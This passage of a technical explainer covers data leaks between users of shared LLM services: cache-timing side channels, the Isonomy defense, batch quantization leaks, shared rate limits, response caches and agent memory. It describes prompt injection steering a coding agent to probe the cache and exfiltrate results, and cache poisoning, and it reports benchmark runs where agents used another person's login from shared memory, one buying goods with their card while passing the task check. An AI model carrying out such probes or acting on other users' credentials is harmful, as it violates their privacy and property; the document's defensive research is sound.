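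People review some of an agent's actions, but not very closely. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Permission prompts also cover only commands and file changes, not the text the agent sends to the model.

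An agent may also follow instructions planted in a web page or document it reads, which is called prompt injection. Sun and Xiao argue that such instructions could make an agent probe for other requests under the same key, then pass the result on through the network or a file. They sent the probes in their experiments themselves, so the paper does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

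Finally, people steal credentials. A thief with an API key gets the provider's raw responses, including the cached-token counts.

### Three cases

The argument is much stronger for some uses than for others:

| Premise | A person chatting alone | A coding agent that reads web pages | One employee's two agents for different clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests should not reveal others | Little at stake, since she wrote them all | Applies, since colleagues may share a workspace | Applies, since each agent needs only one client's material |
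| Nobody reviews the requests | False | Mostly true | Mostly true |
| Injected text could misuse the key | Unlikely without tools | Possible if the agent can run commands and reach the key | Possible if an agent reads outside documents |
| Someone could steal the credential | A stolen login usually exposes the chat history anyway | A stolen key allows direct probing | A stolen key allows direct probing |

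A boundary around the end user is enough for a person chatting alone, because she could learn from a cache hit only that she had sent the text before.

The coding agent is more exposed. A web page could tell it to send a leaked design document to the model, check the token count for a cache hit, and include the result in its next web request. If the developer uses Claude Code with an organization's account, a hit could reveal that a colleague was working on the document, because their sessions share a workspace. However, the colleague's first message would often come before the document, so the attacker would often have to guess that message too.

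The best case for a boundary below the end user is one person running agents for different clients. Suppose Alice has one agent reviewing a supply agreement for one client and another preparing a bid for a second client. With one key per end user, both agents share a cache. Alice is allowed to know about both clients' business, but the second client may see what the second agent produces. Information could leak without an attack. If Alice's firm passed on its token costs, the second client could infer from an unexpected caching discount on its bill that someone had already processed the same text.

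Here the right boundary is the client's matter, which may include many sessions but is only part of what Alice does.

### How Isonomy hides a cache hit

Isonomy isolates every request by default. A request can join a sharing group by including the group's name, and requests in the same group reuse one another's cached work. A group cannot span accounts.

Isonomy still uses matching cached text that came from outside the group, but the sender sees the timing, token count and price of a cache miss. Sun and Xiao use the term "miss twin" for the hypothetical version of the request that actually misses the cache.

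Suppose Alice's second agent sends a document that her first agent has already sent, and the agents are in different groups. The request goes through these steps:

1. The gateway, which assigns requests to machines, works out where the request would go if only its own group's entries were in the cache. The queue on that machine determines the twin's timing.
2. The gateway may run the request on a different machine that holds the cached text, if it expects the result to be ready before the twin's.
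3. That machine reuses the stored states and finishes early.
4. The gateway holds the first token until the twin would have produced one, and reports the twin's token counts.

The first step prevents a leak through routing. A gateway often sends a request to the machine that has its text cached, where the queue may be longer or shorter than elsewhere. In a test that hid cache hits without correcting for this difference in queues, the upper bound on the attacker's advantage reached 0.433 when an idle second machine had just rejoined the cluster.

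Isonomy can time the release in two ways. Its prediction mode works out which processing steps the twin would have needed and estimates how long they would have taken. It then adds a random margin based on recent prediction errors:

release time = the later of (time the token is ready) and (twin's predicted time + random margin)

If the prediction is 1.20 seconds and the margin is 0.02 seconds, a hit ready after 0.40 seconds and a miss ready after 1.19 seconds both go out at 1.22 seconds. An attacker can learn something only when a token is not ready by then. The researchers chose margins that limit the attacker's advantage to 0.01 in theory, provided that hits are ready in time and the error estimates are accurate.

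The execution mode reserves the processing time that the hit saved and uses it for other waiting requests. The twin's schedule then runs, so nobody has to predict it. If no suitable request is waiting, the machine processes dummy tokens, which wastes capacity.

### Leakage and throughput in the tests

The researchers tested both modes with every request in its own group. The table gives 95% upper bounds on the advantage of a single probe with 7,168 matching tokens.

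| Machines | No protection | Prediction mode | Execution mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.249 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.216 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.186 | 0.019 | 0.027 |

All six bounds for Isonomy were low enough to be explained by noise, as were those for 2,048 matching tokens. Even the highest, 0.051, would mean an attacker guesses correctly less than 53% of the time.

Throughput, the amount of work the machines complete at full load, differed much more between the designs. These are shares of the throughput without protection, on two machines:

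| Arrangement | Session workload | More text shared between accounts | Mooncake chatbot trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isonomy, prediction mode | 98.4% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Isolation by account | 94.5% | 80.2% | 72.0% |
| Isonomy, execution mode | 47.7% | 51.2% | 75.0% |
| Fresh salt for each request | 38.1% | 43.4% | 72.0% |

Although its boundary is stricter, the prediction mode kept more throughput than account isolation because it still reuses one account's cached work for another. The Mooncake trace has no account labels, so the researchers treated every cache hit in it as a hit between accounts. This is why account isolation did no better than a fresh salt on that trace.

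Giving each request a fresh salt is the simplest way to isolate it, but then no request can reuse cached work, even from earlier turns of its own conversation. On the session workload, a provider would need about 2.6 times as many machines to do the same work.

The prediction mode's main drawback is delay. On the session workload, it held hits for an average of 340 milliseconds and misses for 19 milliseconds. At light load, it added 0.35 to 0.46 seconds to the 90th-percentile time to first token, so it could not meet a target of half a second.

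The testbed was also much simpler than a commercial service. The main tests used one small model, and every request ended at its first token. The researchers measured security on at most eight machines. They estimated from simulations that the prediction mode would keep 85% to 86% of unprotected throughput on a cluster of 4,096 machines.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use different parts of the network for different tokens, needed extra changes because their speed depends on the text. On one such model, the unmodified execution mode leaked with an advantage of 0.68 to 0.80. The modified versions of both modes returned every measurement to within noise.

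The design also assumes that customers can't detect how much work others are sending. Sun and Xiao's tests of three commercial APIs found no sign that they could, but the assumption may not hold everywhere.

### The conversation as a sharing group

Hiding every cache hit makes requests more expensive and slower. Suppose Alice asks five questions about her contract, each in its own group. At OpenAI's usual relative prices, the application would pay at least 5 times the normal price of processing the contract once, compared with 1.65 times if the requests could share cached work. Each answer would also start as slowly as the first. On the test machines, which took about a third of a second to process 4,096 tokens, a 33,000-token prompt would take at least 2.7 seconds.

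A conversation is a natural sharing group because each request repeats the earlier turns. In the session workload, 89% of the reusable tokens were reused within one conversation. When the researchers made each conversation a group, the execution mode's throughput rose from 47.7% to 101.5% of the unprotected level, in a single run. The mode then served 62% of prompt tokens from the cache, the same share as without protection.

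The 89% partly reflects how the researchers built the workload, in which 59% of requests continue a conversation. Real traffic varies widely. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of reuse in 15 workloads, and Wang and colleagues measured it in their two coding-agent clusters.

| Workload | Share of reuse within one session | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
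| SWE-bench, a set of coding tasks | 99.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| Generated session workload | 89% | Sun and Xiao |
| Coding agents on Bailian, May 2026 | At least about 67% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen Code, an earlier Bailian trace | 47% | Chen and colleagues |
| Single-turn API calls and RAGBench document questions | 0% | Chen and colleagues |

A session boundary would eliminate little reuse in the first two workloads and all of it in the last. Much of the loss is avoidable when the shared text is public. In SWE-bench, 99% of the cross-session hits were on the system prompt and tool definitions, which an application could share safely while salting the rest. That would help less in RAGBench, where 46 of the 49 cross-session hits per session came from retrieved documents. An application would have to decide whether those documents were safe to share.

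The boundary also has to include an agent's sub-agents. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the reuse between sessions to agents that start sub-agents with a copy of their own context. If each sub-agent had a separate group, it would have to process that context again. Using one group for the whole run avoids this.

Providers normally receive no session identifier, so *SMetric* infers sessions to route requests. It counts the earlier messages in a prompt to determine whether a session is new, then sends later turns to the machine with the longest cached match. This works for routing but would fail as a security boundary, because an attacker's request that began with another user's conversation would look like that user's next message.

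The application therefore has to supply the group. It can already create a session boundary on some services by changing the salt or isolation key with each conversation. As with per-user keys, the server should choose the value, so that a hijacked agent can't name another session's group.

Chen and colleagues recommend that applications also tell the server when a session ends, so it can delete cache entries nobody will reuse. In one consumer chat workload with a five-minute timeout, finished sessions accounted for 51% of the cache space used over time.

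### Costs and risks that remain

No commercial provider has been shown to run Isonomy, and an application can't add it from outside. The provider would have to change its gateway and scheduler and accept slower first tokens on hidden hits.

The loss of speed and discounts is not specific to Isonomy. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao prove that any benefit a customer can observe from other accounts' text also reveals something about that text. If k other accounts have sent a text and a single test may leak an advantage of at most ε, removing the text from their requests can change what the customer observes by at most:

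k × ε

When ε is zero, the customer gains nothing from other accounts' text. The provider can still save computation by reusing that text, but passing the saving on as a faster answer or a lower price would reveal the reuse. The same trade-off applies to two sessions within an account, so a group should be as large as its members' trust allows.

A hijacked agent can also do much of its damage without a cache. If it can open a client's files and reach the internet, it can send the files out, which is far worse than confirming through the cache that someone has processed a document the attacker already has. On the Claude API, it might also use files that another API key added to the same workspace. Most coding agents should therefore have limits on files, network access and credentials, and separate tools and memory for each session, before they get a finer cache boundary.

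The cache matters more once each agent's file access is limited. If Alice's second agent can open only the second client's folder but can still send arbitrary prompts to the model, it can use a shared cache to test whether the first client's documents are cached. A separate cache key for each client prevents this and still lets each agent reuse its own cached work.

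## Shared batches, queues and rate limits

A cache salt limits whose stored work a request may reuse, but it does not give the request its own queue, computation or quota. Alice's and Bob's requests can therefore still affect each other even if the application gives each firm a separate salt.

### How an engine fills each step

An inference engine allocates each step's token budget first to requests already in progress. A request that is generating output uses one token, and one whose prompt is partly processed uses as many as remain in the prompt, within the budget. Waiting requests get whatever is left. The next step starts as soon as this one ends.

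In October 2026, Sun and Xiao read the code or documentation for the schedulers of ten engines, including vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and llama.cpp. All ten schedulers work in steps and by default admit requests in order of arrival, regardless of who sent them. Their default budgets range from 768 to 16,384 tokens per step.

The salt matters only when the engine checks how much of a prompt is already in the cache. Suppose the contract application runs on its own vLLM server with a budget of 2,048 tokens per step. Alice uploads a contract, which leaves 30,020 tokens to process. Right after her, Bob asks a 20-token question about a contract already cached under his own firm's salt. Alice's prompt fills 14 steps and part of a fifteenth, so Bob's question has to wait for the fifteenth. A full step took about 156 milliseconds on the GPU in Sun and Xiao's tests. At that speed, Bob waits more than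 two seconds for a request that needs 1% of a step's token budget.

Bob can infer from that delay that the server was busy, but not what Alice sent. A cache hit can let him use the same queue to test for a particular text.

### A cache hit speeds up the requests behind it

A cache hit shortens the wait of every request queued behind it by about the full time saved, because each one was waiting for the same work.

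*Where the Savings Go* measures this on an otherwise idle vLLM server. Sun and Xiao sent a probe followed by 16 short requests with unrelated text. All 16 short requests finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier when the probe's first 1,024 tokens were in the cache than when those tokens were not.

Much smaller hits can have a larger effect because the server processes work in whole steps. Suppose a 16-token hit at the front of a queue makes the requests fit their steps exactly. Without the hit, those 16 tokens push the end of the next request into the following step, which does the same to the request after it, and so on down the queue. In a test built this way, seven of eight listeners finished a full step earlier after a 16-token hit. The listeners' times gave an advantage of 0.987 in detecting the hit, compared with 0.07 for the probe's own response time.

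An attacker can therefore detect a probe's cache hit without observing the probe itself. The listener requests do not need to contain the secret text, and they can come from different accounts.

Other people's requests make the signal harder to read, so the researchers replayed a public record of Microsoft Azure traffic as background load. The attacker surrounded each probe with a short burst of listeners and counted the steps in which the listeners finished. The table gives the attacker's advantage in a single test on L40S GPU servers running at up to half capacity.

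| Machines and routing | 1,024-token text | 4,096-token text |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Two, with requests sent to the machine that has their text cached | 0.87–0.88 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Four, with the same routing | 0.60–0.71 | 0.90–0.98 |
| Four, used in rotation, with a probe sent to each | 0.34–0.41 | 0.62–0.74 |

On one machine, the test also worked for texts of 256 tokens. The earlier test, run from inside the victim's account, could not detect matches of 2,048 tokens from the probe's own response time. Short prompts are therefore less safe on a small server than the earlier result suggests.

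The method needs a quiet moment. If other requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that none arrives during a window of w seconds is:

e^(−λw)

The window lasted at least 22 milliseconds on the test machine. It stays free of other requests at most 80% of the time when ten arrive per second, and at most 11% when 100 do. The attack can succeed more often than that, because a request that arrives in the window often doesn't affect the reading. At higher loads, the attack fails mainly because the victim's text has already dropped out of the cache.

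Bob would find this very hard to do through the contract application. A test takes roughly 20 to 180 requests of controlled length, sent within a fraction of a second, and the application's processing would spread them out. A relay customer, or someone with a stolen API key, would have much better control over the requests.

### Why salting works and hiding does not

Several proposed defenses keep one shared cache and delay the response to a hit until it looks like a miss. This removes the signal from that response, but the engine still skips the work, so the requests queued behind it start sooner. Sun and Xiao tested an idealized version in which the probe's response revealed nothing, and the listeners still detected hits with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

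Delaying every response at random does not help much either, unless the delays are long. In Addagada's simulation, 20-millisecond noise left the listeners with an advantage of at least 0.98 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more on an idle server. To reduce the advantage to 0.1, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times as long as the time the hit saved each listener, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response.

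If each firm has its own cache salt, Bob's copy of the contract misses the cache whether or not Alice has uploaded hers, so the requests queued behind his wait equally long in both cases.

OpenAI's prompt cache key may not give the same protection. If the server still reuses Alice's cached states for Bob's request, the requests queued behind his could also start sooner.

No method of hiding hits can avoid the trade-off, because any benefit that customers can observe is also a signal. This is why Sun and Xiao could prove the k × ε bound from the previous section.

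Their proof replaces the shared text in the other accounts' requests with random text, one account at a time. Each replacement can change what the customer observes only slightly, since a larger change would reveal the text. After the last replacement, no other account has the text, so there is nothing left to share. The benefit of sharing is therefore at most the sum of those small changes.

For example, suppose three other accounts have sent a text, a test for it may have an advantage of at most 0.01, and requests time out after 10 seconds. Reusing the text can then improve the customer's average response time by at most:

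10 seconds × 3 × 0.01 = 0.3 seconds

The theorem assumes that the attacker stays within the provider's rate limits and that other accounts do not change their requests based on the content of the answers. Its definition of leakage covers the worst case, including an idle server, so a provider that accepted leaks at quiet times could offer customers more. The theorem does not cover mixture-of-experts models.

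In one design, the provider keeps the whole saving. It simulates a scheduler that treats every hit on another account's text as a miss, then releases all responses on the simulated schedule. The skipped work becomes idle time, which saves energy but doesn't speed up any response. The provider has to add pauses because it doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. In one illustration, with a possible hit in every step, the pauses used up the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

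### Can customers of large providers see each other's load?

*Where the Savings Go* did not test any commercial service. *Isonomy*, by Sun and Xiao, tested whether customers of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs could detect work the service was doing for someone else. Customers who cannot detect that work also cannot detect the smaller change that a cache hit would make to it.

In each trial, one request contained either a long new prompt or just 64 tokens, chosen at random. Four listeners went out just before it and 16 just after. The long prompt took noticeably longer to answer, so it did add work. The researchers then tried to tell from the listeners' response times alone whether the long prompt had been there. These are the 95% upper bounds on their advantage:

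| API | Long prompt | From one listener | From the whole burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 131,000 tokens | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| OpenAI | 98,000 tokens | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| Gemini | 98,000 tokens | 0.035 | 0.148 |

All six bounds are low enough for noise alone to explain them. An advantage of 0.037 would mean guessing correctly less than 52% of the time. The bounds for whole bursts are looser, partly because there were fewer bursts than listeners. With the Gemini result, an attacker could be right 57% of the time. Using listeners from another workspace, project or organization made no detectable difference.

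One likely reason is that a large provider has many machines, and the listeners may rarely have shared one with the long prompt. To make sharing a machine more likely, the researchers also ran trials in which all the requests began with the same cached text. OpenAI sends such requests to a machine that has the text. The listeners still detected nothing, but with only 196 trials, the bound for a single OpenAI listener was 0.138.

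Noise would also have hidden small effects. The laboratory attack depended on seeing which listeners finished in the same step. On Anthropic's API, the timings of listeners in one burst typically differed by 100 to 190 milliseconds, about as long as a whole step on the laboratory server, and the listeners returned in nearly random order.

These tests are good evidence that an ordinary customer of these three APIs cannot easily use the queue to spy on others. They are weaker evidence that a patient attacker could not, because they covered one small model per company and a few ways of analyzing the timings. Such an attacker might wait for a quiet period or find a way to reach a particular machine.

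The results are also weak evidence about smaller services. A company that runs its own vLLM server, or rents a dedicated deployment with one or two machines, has a setup much closer to the one in the laboratory. If the contract company did this, giving each firm a salt would matter more than on a large provider's API, because Alice's and Bob's requests would often be in the same queue.

### When the batch changes the answer

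When batching changes a response, the cause is usually rounding error. The change becomes a privacy problem if it depends on the text of another request in the batch in a way that an attacker can work out.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, found such a dependence in dynamic quantization. Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by rounding its numbers to a small set of values. With eight-bit integers there are 256 values, and the engine spaces them according to the range of numbers it has to cover:

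spacing = (largest number − smallest number) / 255

In the dynamic version, the engine works out this range while it processes the requests. If it uses one range for the whole batch, a large number from Alice's request changes how Bob's numbers are rounded. Suppose Bob's numbers run from −1 to 1. Without Alice's request, the spacing is 0.008, and 0.300 becomes 0.298. If Alice's request contributes a 10, the spacing grows to 0.043, and Bob's 0.300 becomes 0.302. Such differences pass through the model's layers and slightly change the probabilities it assigns to Bob's next word.

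The researchers showed that an attacker could use those changes to recover text from the other request. They tested three very small language models with 1 million to 135 million parameters, using batches of two requests. The attacker knew the model, could run it with guessed text, and saw the probability of the most likely next token. In the runs that finished within four hours, the attack recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in sequences of up to 20 tokens.

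Unlike a cache probe, this attack does not need a copy of the victim's document. It targets the decode phase, so it would expose the answer Alice receives more directly than the contract she uploaded. It worked best on text to which the model assigned a high probability. With a model trained on children's stories, all 100 runs on such stories finished in time, but only eight of 100 runs on news articles did.

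The attack would be harder on a commercial service because the attacker has to share a batch with the victim and see token probabilities, which the contract application would not show Bob. Larger batches also add noise. When Foerster and colleagues sent the same short prompt 20 times to a Llama model through OpenRouter, with random sampling turned off, the probabilities varied between responses. They did not attack a commercial service, so it is unclear whether the signal would be detectable there.

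A cache salt gives no protection, because two requests with different salts can still run in the same batch. Calculating a separate range for each token fixes the problem, because Alice's numbers then never affect how Bob's are rounded. Many engines already do this for eight-bit integers, and it can be both faster and more accurate. But in April 2026, vLLM's online mode for eight-bit floating-point numbers still used one range for the whole batch by default, as did the standard dynamic quantization functions of the general-purpose frameworks PyTorch and ONNX Runtime.

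An earlier attack used a different kind of competition within a batch. In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert (a part of the network) selects which of the batch's tokens to process, so one person's tokens can displace another's. According to Foerster and colleagues, *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker in the same batch could steal a victim's prompt by exploiting how the model breaks ties. The attacker had to know the model's internals and control the rest of the batch.

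A more general remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that give the same result for a request regardless of which other requests share its batch. Sun and Xiao note that vLLM 0.26 lacks them.

### One quota for all end users

Queues and batches can affect customers with different accounts, while quotas mostly affect people within the same account, where one person's use can stop another from working.

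OpenAI sets its rate limits for organizations and projects. According to its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, the limits "are not individual user allowances". Anthropic's *Rate limits* says that Anthropic sets limits for each organization and that customers can set lower ones for their workspaces. With either provider, Alice and Bob share one allowance if the contract application sends their requests through the same project or workspace.

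On the Claude API, the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5 is 2 million input tokens per minute, not counting tokens read from the cache. A new contract uses 30,020 of these tokens, so the application can handle about 66 new contracts a minute. If Bob's firm uploads an archive of several hundred, the application may exhaust its allowance, in which case Alice's next upload will fail. The allowance refills continuously, so Alice can work again soon after Bob's uploads slow down.

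A spending cap can shut her out for longer. Organizations on Anthropic's Start tier can spend at most $500 a month. Writing each contract to the cache costs 15 cents, so about 3,300 uploads would reach the cap, even without counting the cost of the answers. At 66 uploads a minute, that takes 50 minutes. The application then stops working for every end user until the next month, unless the company gets a higher limit.

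A sudden increase in traffic can cause errors even below these limits. OpenAI advises customers who send more than 1 million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Anthropic has similar limits on how quickly traffic can grow and warns that a burst of a few seconds can trigger them. OpenAI also counts failed requests toward the per-minute limit, so an application that keeps resending Bob's rejected uploads uses up requests that Alice could have made.

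Providers offer some ways to divide a quota, but few apply to individual end users. OpenAI lets a customer set a monthly spending limit for each API key. With one key per law firm, the contract company could stop Bob's firm from spending everyone's budget, but the firms would still share the project's rate limit.

On the Claude API, the company could give each firm a workspace with its own cap. The caps guarantee each firm its share only if they add up to no more than the organization's limit. Under a limit of 2 million tokens per minute, for example, caps of 1 million are enough to protect two firms but not three. According to Anthropic, only the Claude Code workspace has monthly spending limits for individual users, and those users are members of the organization.

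Most applications must therefore count each end user's requests themselves. OpenAI recommends a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. A daily limit alone would not stop Bob's firm from using the whole allowance in one minute, so the contract application also needs a short-term limit. It could send large archives through the providers' batch services, which are slower but have separate rate limits. This would leave the ordinary allowance for people waiting for an answer.

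A shared quota can also reveal information, because both providers return the remaining allowance with each response. On the Claude API, sending a new contract lowers the remaining input allowance by about 30,000 tokens, while sending a cached one hardly changes it. The allowance can therefore reveal a cache hit much as the token count does, although other people's requests also change it. For this reason, Sun and Xiao require Isonomy to count a hidden hit as a miss in rate limits too. Bob normally can't see these figures, but a relay that forwarded them would show its customers how busy the others were.

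### The boundary for each shared resource

The table compares the boundaries that apply to Alice and Bob when they use the same application. For queues and batches, it describes the engines that researchers have examined, but large providers may use their own.

| Shared resource | Boundary enforced | How to separate two end users |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt cache | Organization and region at OpenAI, workspace on the Claude API | A separate salt or workspace, where the service supports it |
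| Queue | None in the engines' default schedulers | Separate machines |
| Batch arithmetic | None by default in some quantization modes; separate ranges for each token close that leak | Batch-invariant kernels, or separate machines |
| Rate limit | Organization, with limits for projects or workspaces inside it | Limits in the application, or capped workspaces that fit within the total |
| Monthly spending | Organization, with optional limits for projects, workspaces or OpenAI API keys | A budget for each end user in the application |

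## Shared context: response caches, memory and conversation state

In the forum thread *Caching in LLM Apps*, a developer asks whether one user's account balance could reach another user through a proxy's cache or the provider's own. These caches can work very differently. A provider's prompt cache stores computation, so Bob benefits from Alice's entry only if he sends the same text, and the model still writes him a new answer. A response cache stores finished answers, so a mistaken hit gives Bob what the model wrote for Alice. A shared memory or a misrouted conversation can also give him her text, even if he isn't looking for it.

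### "What is my balance?"

Suppose the contract-review company sells prepaid credit, and its assistant can look up how much a firm has left. To save money, the company puts a response cache in front of the assistant. Alice asks, "What is my balance?"

1. The cache computes a key from her question and finds no entry.
2. The assistant identifies Alice's firm from her login and looks up its account.
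3. The model writes, "Your balance is $4,200."
4. The cache stores that sentence under the key.

When Bob types the same question, the cache computes the same key and returns Alice's answer. The company may have good rules about who can read which account, but the cache responds without checking them.

The answer depends on who asked, so the key must too:

unsafe key = H(question)

safe key = H(firm's identity, question)

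If people at the same firm may see different accounts, the cache key must also include the person's identity. More generally, different users or groups must never have the same key, according to *Cache Me, Catch You*, a study by Wu, Ying and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026.

The risk also depends on where the cache sits. A cache between the assistant and the provider can compute its key from the whole prompt, including the balance the assistant looked up. With exact matching, Bob would get Alice's answer only if his prompt contained the same balance. A cache keyed only on the latest question lacks this protection.

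An exact-match cache misses when Bob writes, "How much credit do I have left?" A semantic cache is designed to catch such rewordings. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares that with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. Google, Microsoft, AWS and Alibaba Cloud implement and recommend semantic caching, according to Wu, Ying and colleagues.

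Putting the firm's name in the question may not be enough here, because two questions that differ only in a name can still be similar enough to match. Two long prompts that differ only in a dollar amount can match too. The cache should therefore compare meanings only among entries with the right firm ID.

A bug can cause wrong matches even in an exact-match cache. In July 2025, the gateway company Portkey introduced one while fixing other caching problems. Portkey's *Cache Collision (Now Resolved)* (2025) reports that the bug caused false matches between requests with caching turned on, but not between requests with different accounts, cache partitions, metadata or cache namespaces. An application that sent all its users' requests through one account, without metadata or namespaces to separate them, had no protection from the bug. In the notice, Portkey does not say whether any end user received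 someone else's answer.

### Planting a bad entry

Wu, Ying and colleagues also describe six attacks that involve planting cache entries, in two groups. In the first group, the attacker plants misleading content that the cache will return for other people's requests, so a legal assistant might recommend a fake lawyer. In the second, the attacker causes an automated reviewer to reuse cached work, for example so that it approves harmful content without examining it.

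The researchers tested the attacks on their own copies of open-source software. Their prompt-cache attacks hit the cache every time on vLLM 0.6.4. On GPTCache, a semantic cache, 75% of attempts produced a poisoned hit at a similarity threshold of 0.8. Each successful attack cost well under a dollar.

The vLLM result is an exception to the rule that a prompt cache doesn't pass on anyone's text. The rule holds only if different texts have different keys. This version of vLLM used a weak hash, so an attacker could construct a text with the same key as a victim's prompt. The model would then answer the victim using states computed from the attacker's text. vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix have since adopted defenses that the researchers proposed, and vLLM's current default hash makes such collisions impractical.

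A stronger hash can't secure a semantic cache, which matches different texts by design. Giving each firm its own cache entries would at least keep an answer planted by Bob's firm from reaching Alice's. Separate entries would protect automated reviewers less, because the attacker can submit both the harmless and the harmful content.

### Conversation IDs

Many applications store each conversation in a database and add it to the user's next prompt. The browser sends a conversation ID so that the server knows which one to load. If the IDs are consecutive numbers, Bob can change his from 1841 to 1840. A server that looks up conversations by ID alone might then load Alice's conversation, and the model would answer Bob with her contract in its context.

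Long random IDs are much harder to guess, but Bob might still find one in a shared link or a log file. The server therefore has to check two things:

conversation ID = the ID in the request, and owner = the logged-in user

*memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' memory operations, includes a similar check. In its web interface, someone working with one agent cannot approve, reject or delete another agent's memory by supplying its ID. Every failed check produces the same error, so users can't tell which condition failed. However, everyone shares a single credential, so the interface separates the agents but not the people who operate them.

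In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service from Caura.ai, where three of the researchers work. MemClaw lets each customer divide its agents into groups. In the test, an agent with permission to read only its own group's memories fetched one from another group by ID. The service had correctly identified the agent but checked only that the memory belonged to the same customer. Caura.ai fixed the fault the next day, and 36 further attempts then failed.

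If the contract-review company had used MemClaw with one group per law firm, other MemClaw customers could not have read its memories this way, but an agent working for Bob's firm could have read Alice's firm's memories.

### Searching before or after the ownership check

An agent often searches its memory by meaning instead of fetching an entry by ID. It compares the user's request with stored notes, takes the closest few and adds them to the prompt. If many firms share one store, the application can check ownership at two points:

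| Order | Steps | If the check is missing or faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Filter first | Select the notes of Alice's firm, then find the five closest | The search covers every firm's notes |
| Search first | Find the five closest notes from all firms, then discard those of other firms | Other firms' notes go into the prompt |

Either order keeps Bob's notes out of Alice's prompt if the check works. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study with synthetic users in which pooled search returned other users' entries. Dividing the store, filtering by owner and checking who owned the search results each blocked the leak.

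Searching before checking who owns each note can still leave Alice with nothing useful, because the five closest notes may all belong to other firms. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this might happen. They put 763 logins from 99 simulated users into one store, then searched it for notes relevant to 414 tasks. For 84.7% of the apps the tasks required, the top five notes included another user's login. For 79.5%, every note retrieved was someone else's, so a check after the search would have left the agent without a usable login.

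The researchers tried 54 combinations of note styles, queries and search methods. The share of apps whose results included someone else's login ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only dividing the store by user reduced that share to zero.

MemClaw's design also searches by meaning before it applies access rules. In Margalit and colleagues' main test, 72 of 164 searches returned a memory that the searching agent should not have seen, although searching before applying the rules may not have been the cause. In a separate test, none of the 80 searches from outside a group leaked a memory, so the rate evidently depends on the setup.

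Data can also lose its ownership label. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in a memory system that used a model to turn users' notes into short facts. Alice's note about meeting someone at 3 p.m. became a fact about whom she was meeting and where. The system saved this fact without an owner, which made it system memory instead of Alice's. One added line of code, which copied the owner from the original note, fixed the bug before it exposed any outside user's data. Summaries, extracted facts and embeddings all need to keep the owner of the data they came from.

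### What agents do with another person's memory

A login in the wrong prompt is already a leak, but the agent may not use it. So and colleagues separate the steps that lead to a changed account:

chance of harm = chance of exposure × chance that the agent uses the login × chance that this changes the account

DeepSeek Flash used another person's login in none of 60 runs when given ordinary notes from the shared store. When the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, DeepSeek Flash used another person's login in three of 60 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30.

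The researchers then tested a much riskier situation, replacing the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the other person's account, depending on how the login appeared in the memory.

| Presentation | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the user's earlier sessions, no owner named | 31 | 31 | 28 |
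| Same record, with the owner's name added at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner named | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| Same note, with the owner named in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, DeepSeek changed the other person's account in 10 runs. The chance of harm was therefore 1 × 31/35 × 10/31, or 29%. In one run where the record ended with an owner's name, DeepSeek bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed the benchmark's official check. Across three models, 29 runs passed that check while using someone else's account, so a developer who measured only task success would have missed them.

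Naming the owner in the sentence is an easy second defense, but it failed in many runs when the name was wrong, so the server should take the name from the login. The low rates with ordinary notes are also weak evidence about confidential documents, because quoting one sentence from Alice's contract could cause damage, while a stolen password causes damage only if the agent acts on it.

A shared memory can also mislead people without showing them anything private. In Yang, Li and colleagues' *No Attacker Needed* (2026), one user of a hospital database tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition and applies it to a later user who means the calendar year, giving that user a wrong patient count. In the contract application, if Alice's firm defines a "major contract" as one worth over $1 million, the agent might apply that definition to Bob's firm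 and give it an incomplete list of its own major contracts.

Such harmless conventions changed the results of 57% to 71% of later runs in the three datasets that Yang and colleagues tested. These rates do not show how common the problem is in practice, because the researchers chose conventions that could cause errors, paired them with related tasks, and used GPT-4o, an old model. Removing personal conventions before saving a conversation cut the rate from 57% to 6% on a dataset of workplace chat. On one of the two hospital datasets, where the agent also saved code, the rate fell only from 71% to 33%.

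An ownership check in ordinary code does not depend on a model's judgment about what to share, which is still unreliable in newer models. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that labels each piece of information by whether the task needs it and which users may see it. Better system design reduced leaks, but even leading models sometimes passed information to people who should not have had it.

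### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

In the best-documented leak of this kind at a large AI company, on March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. The leak did not involve the model. OpenAI took the service offline and later published a detailed account.

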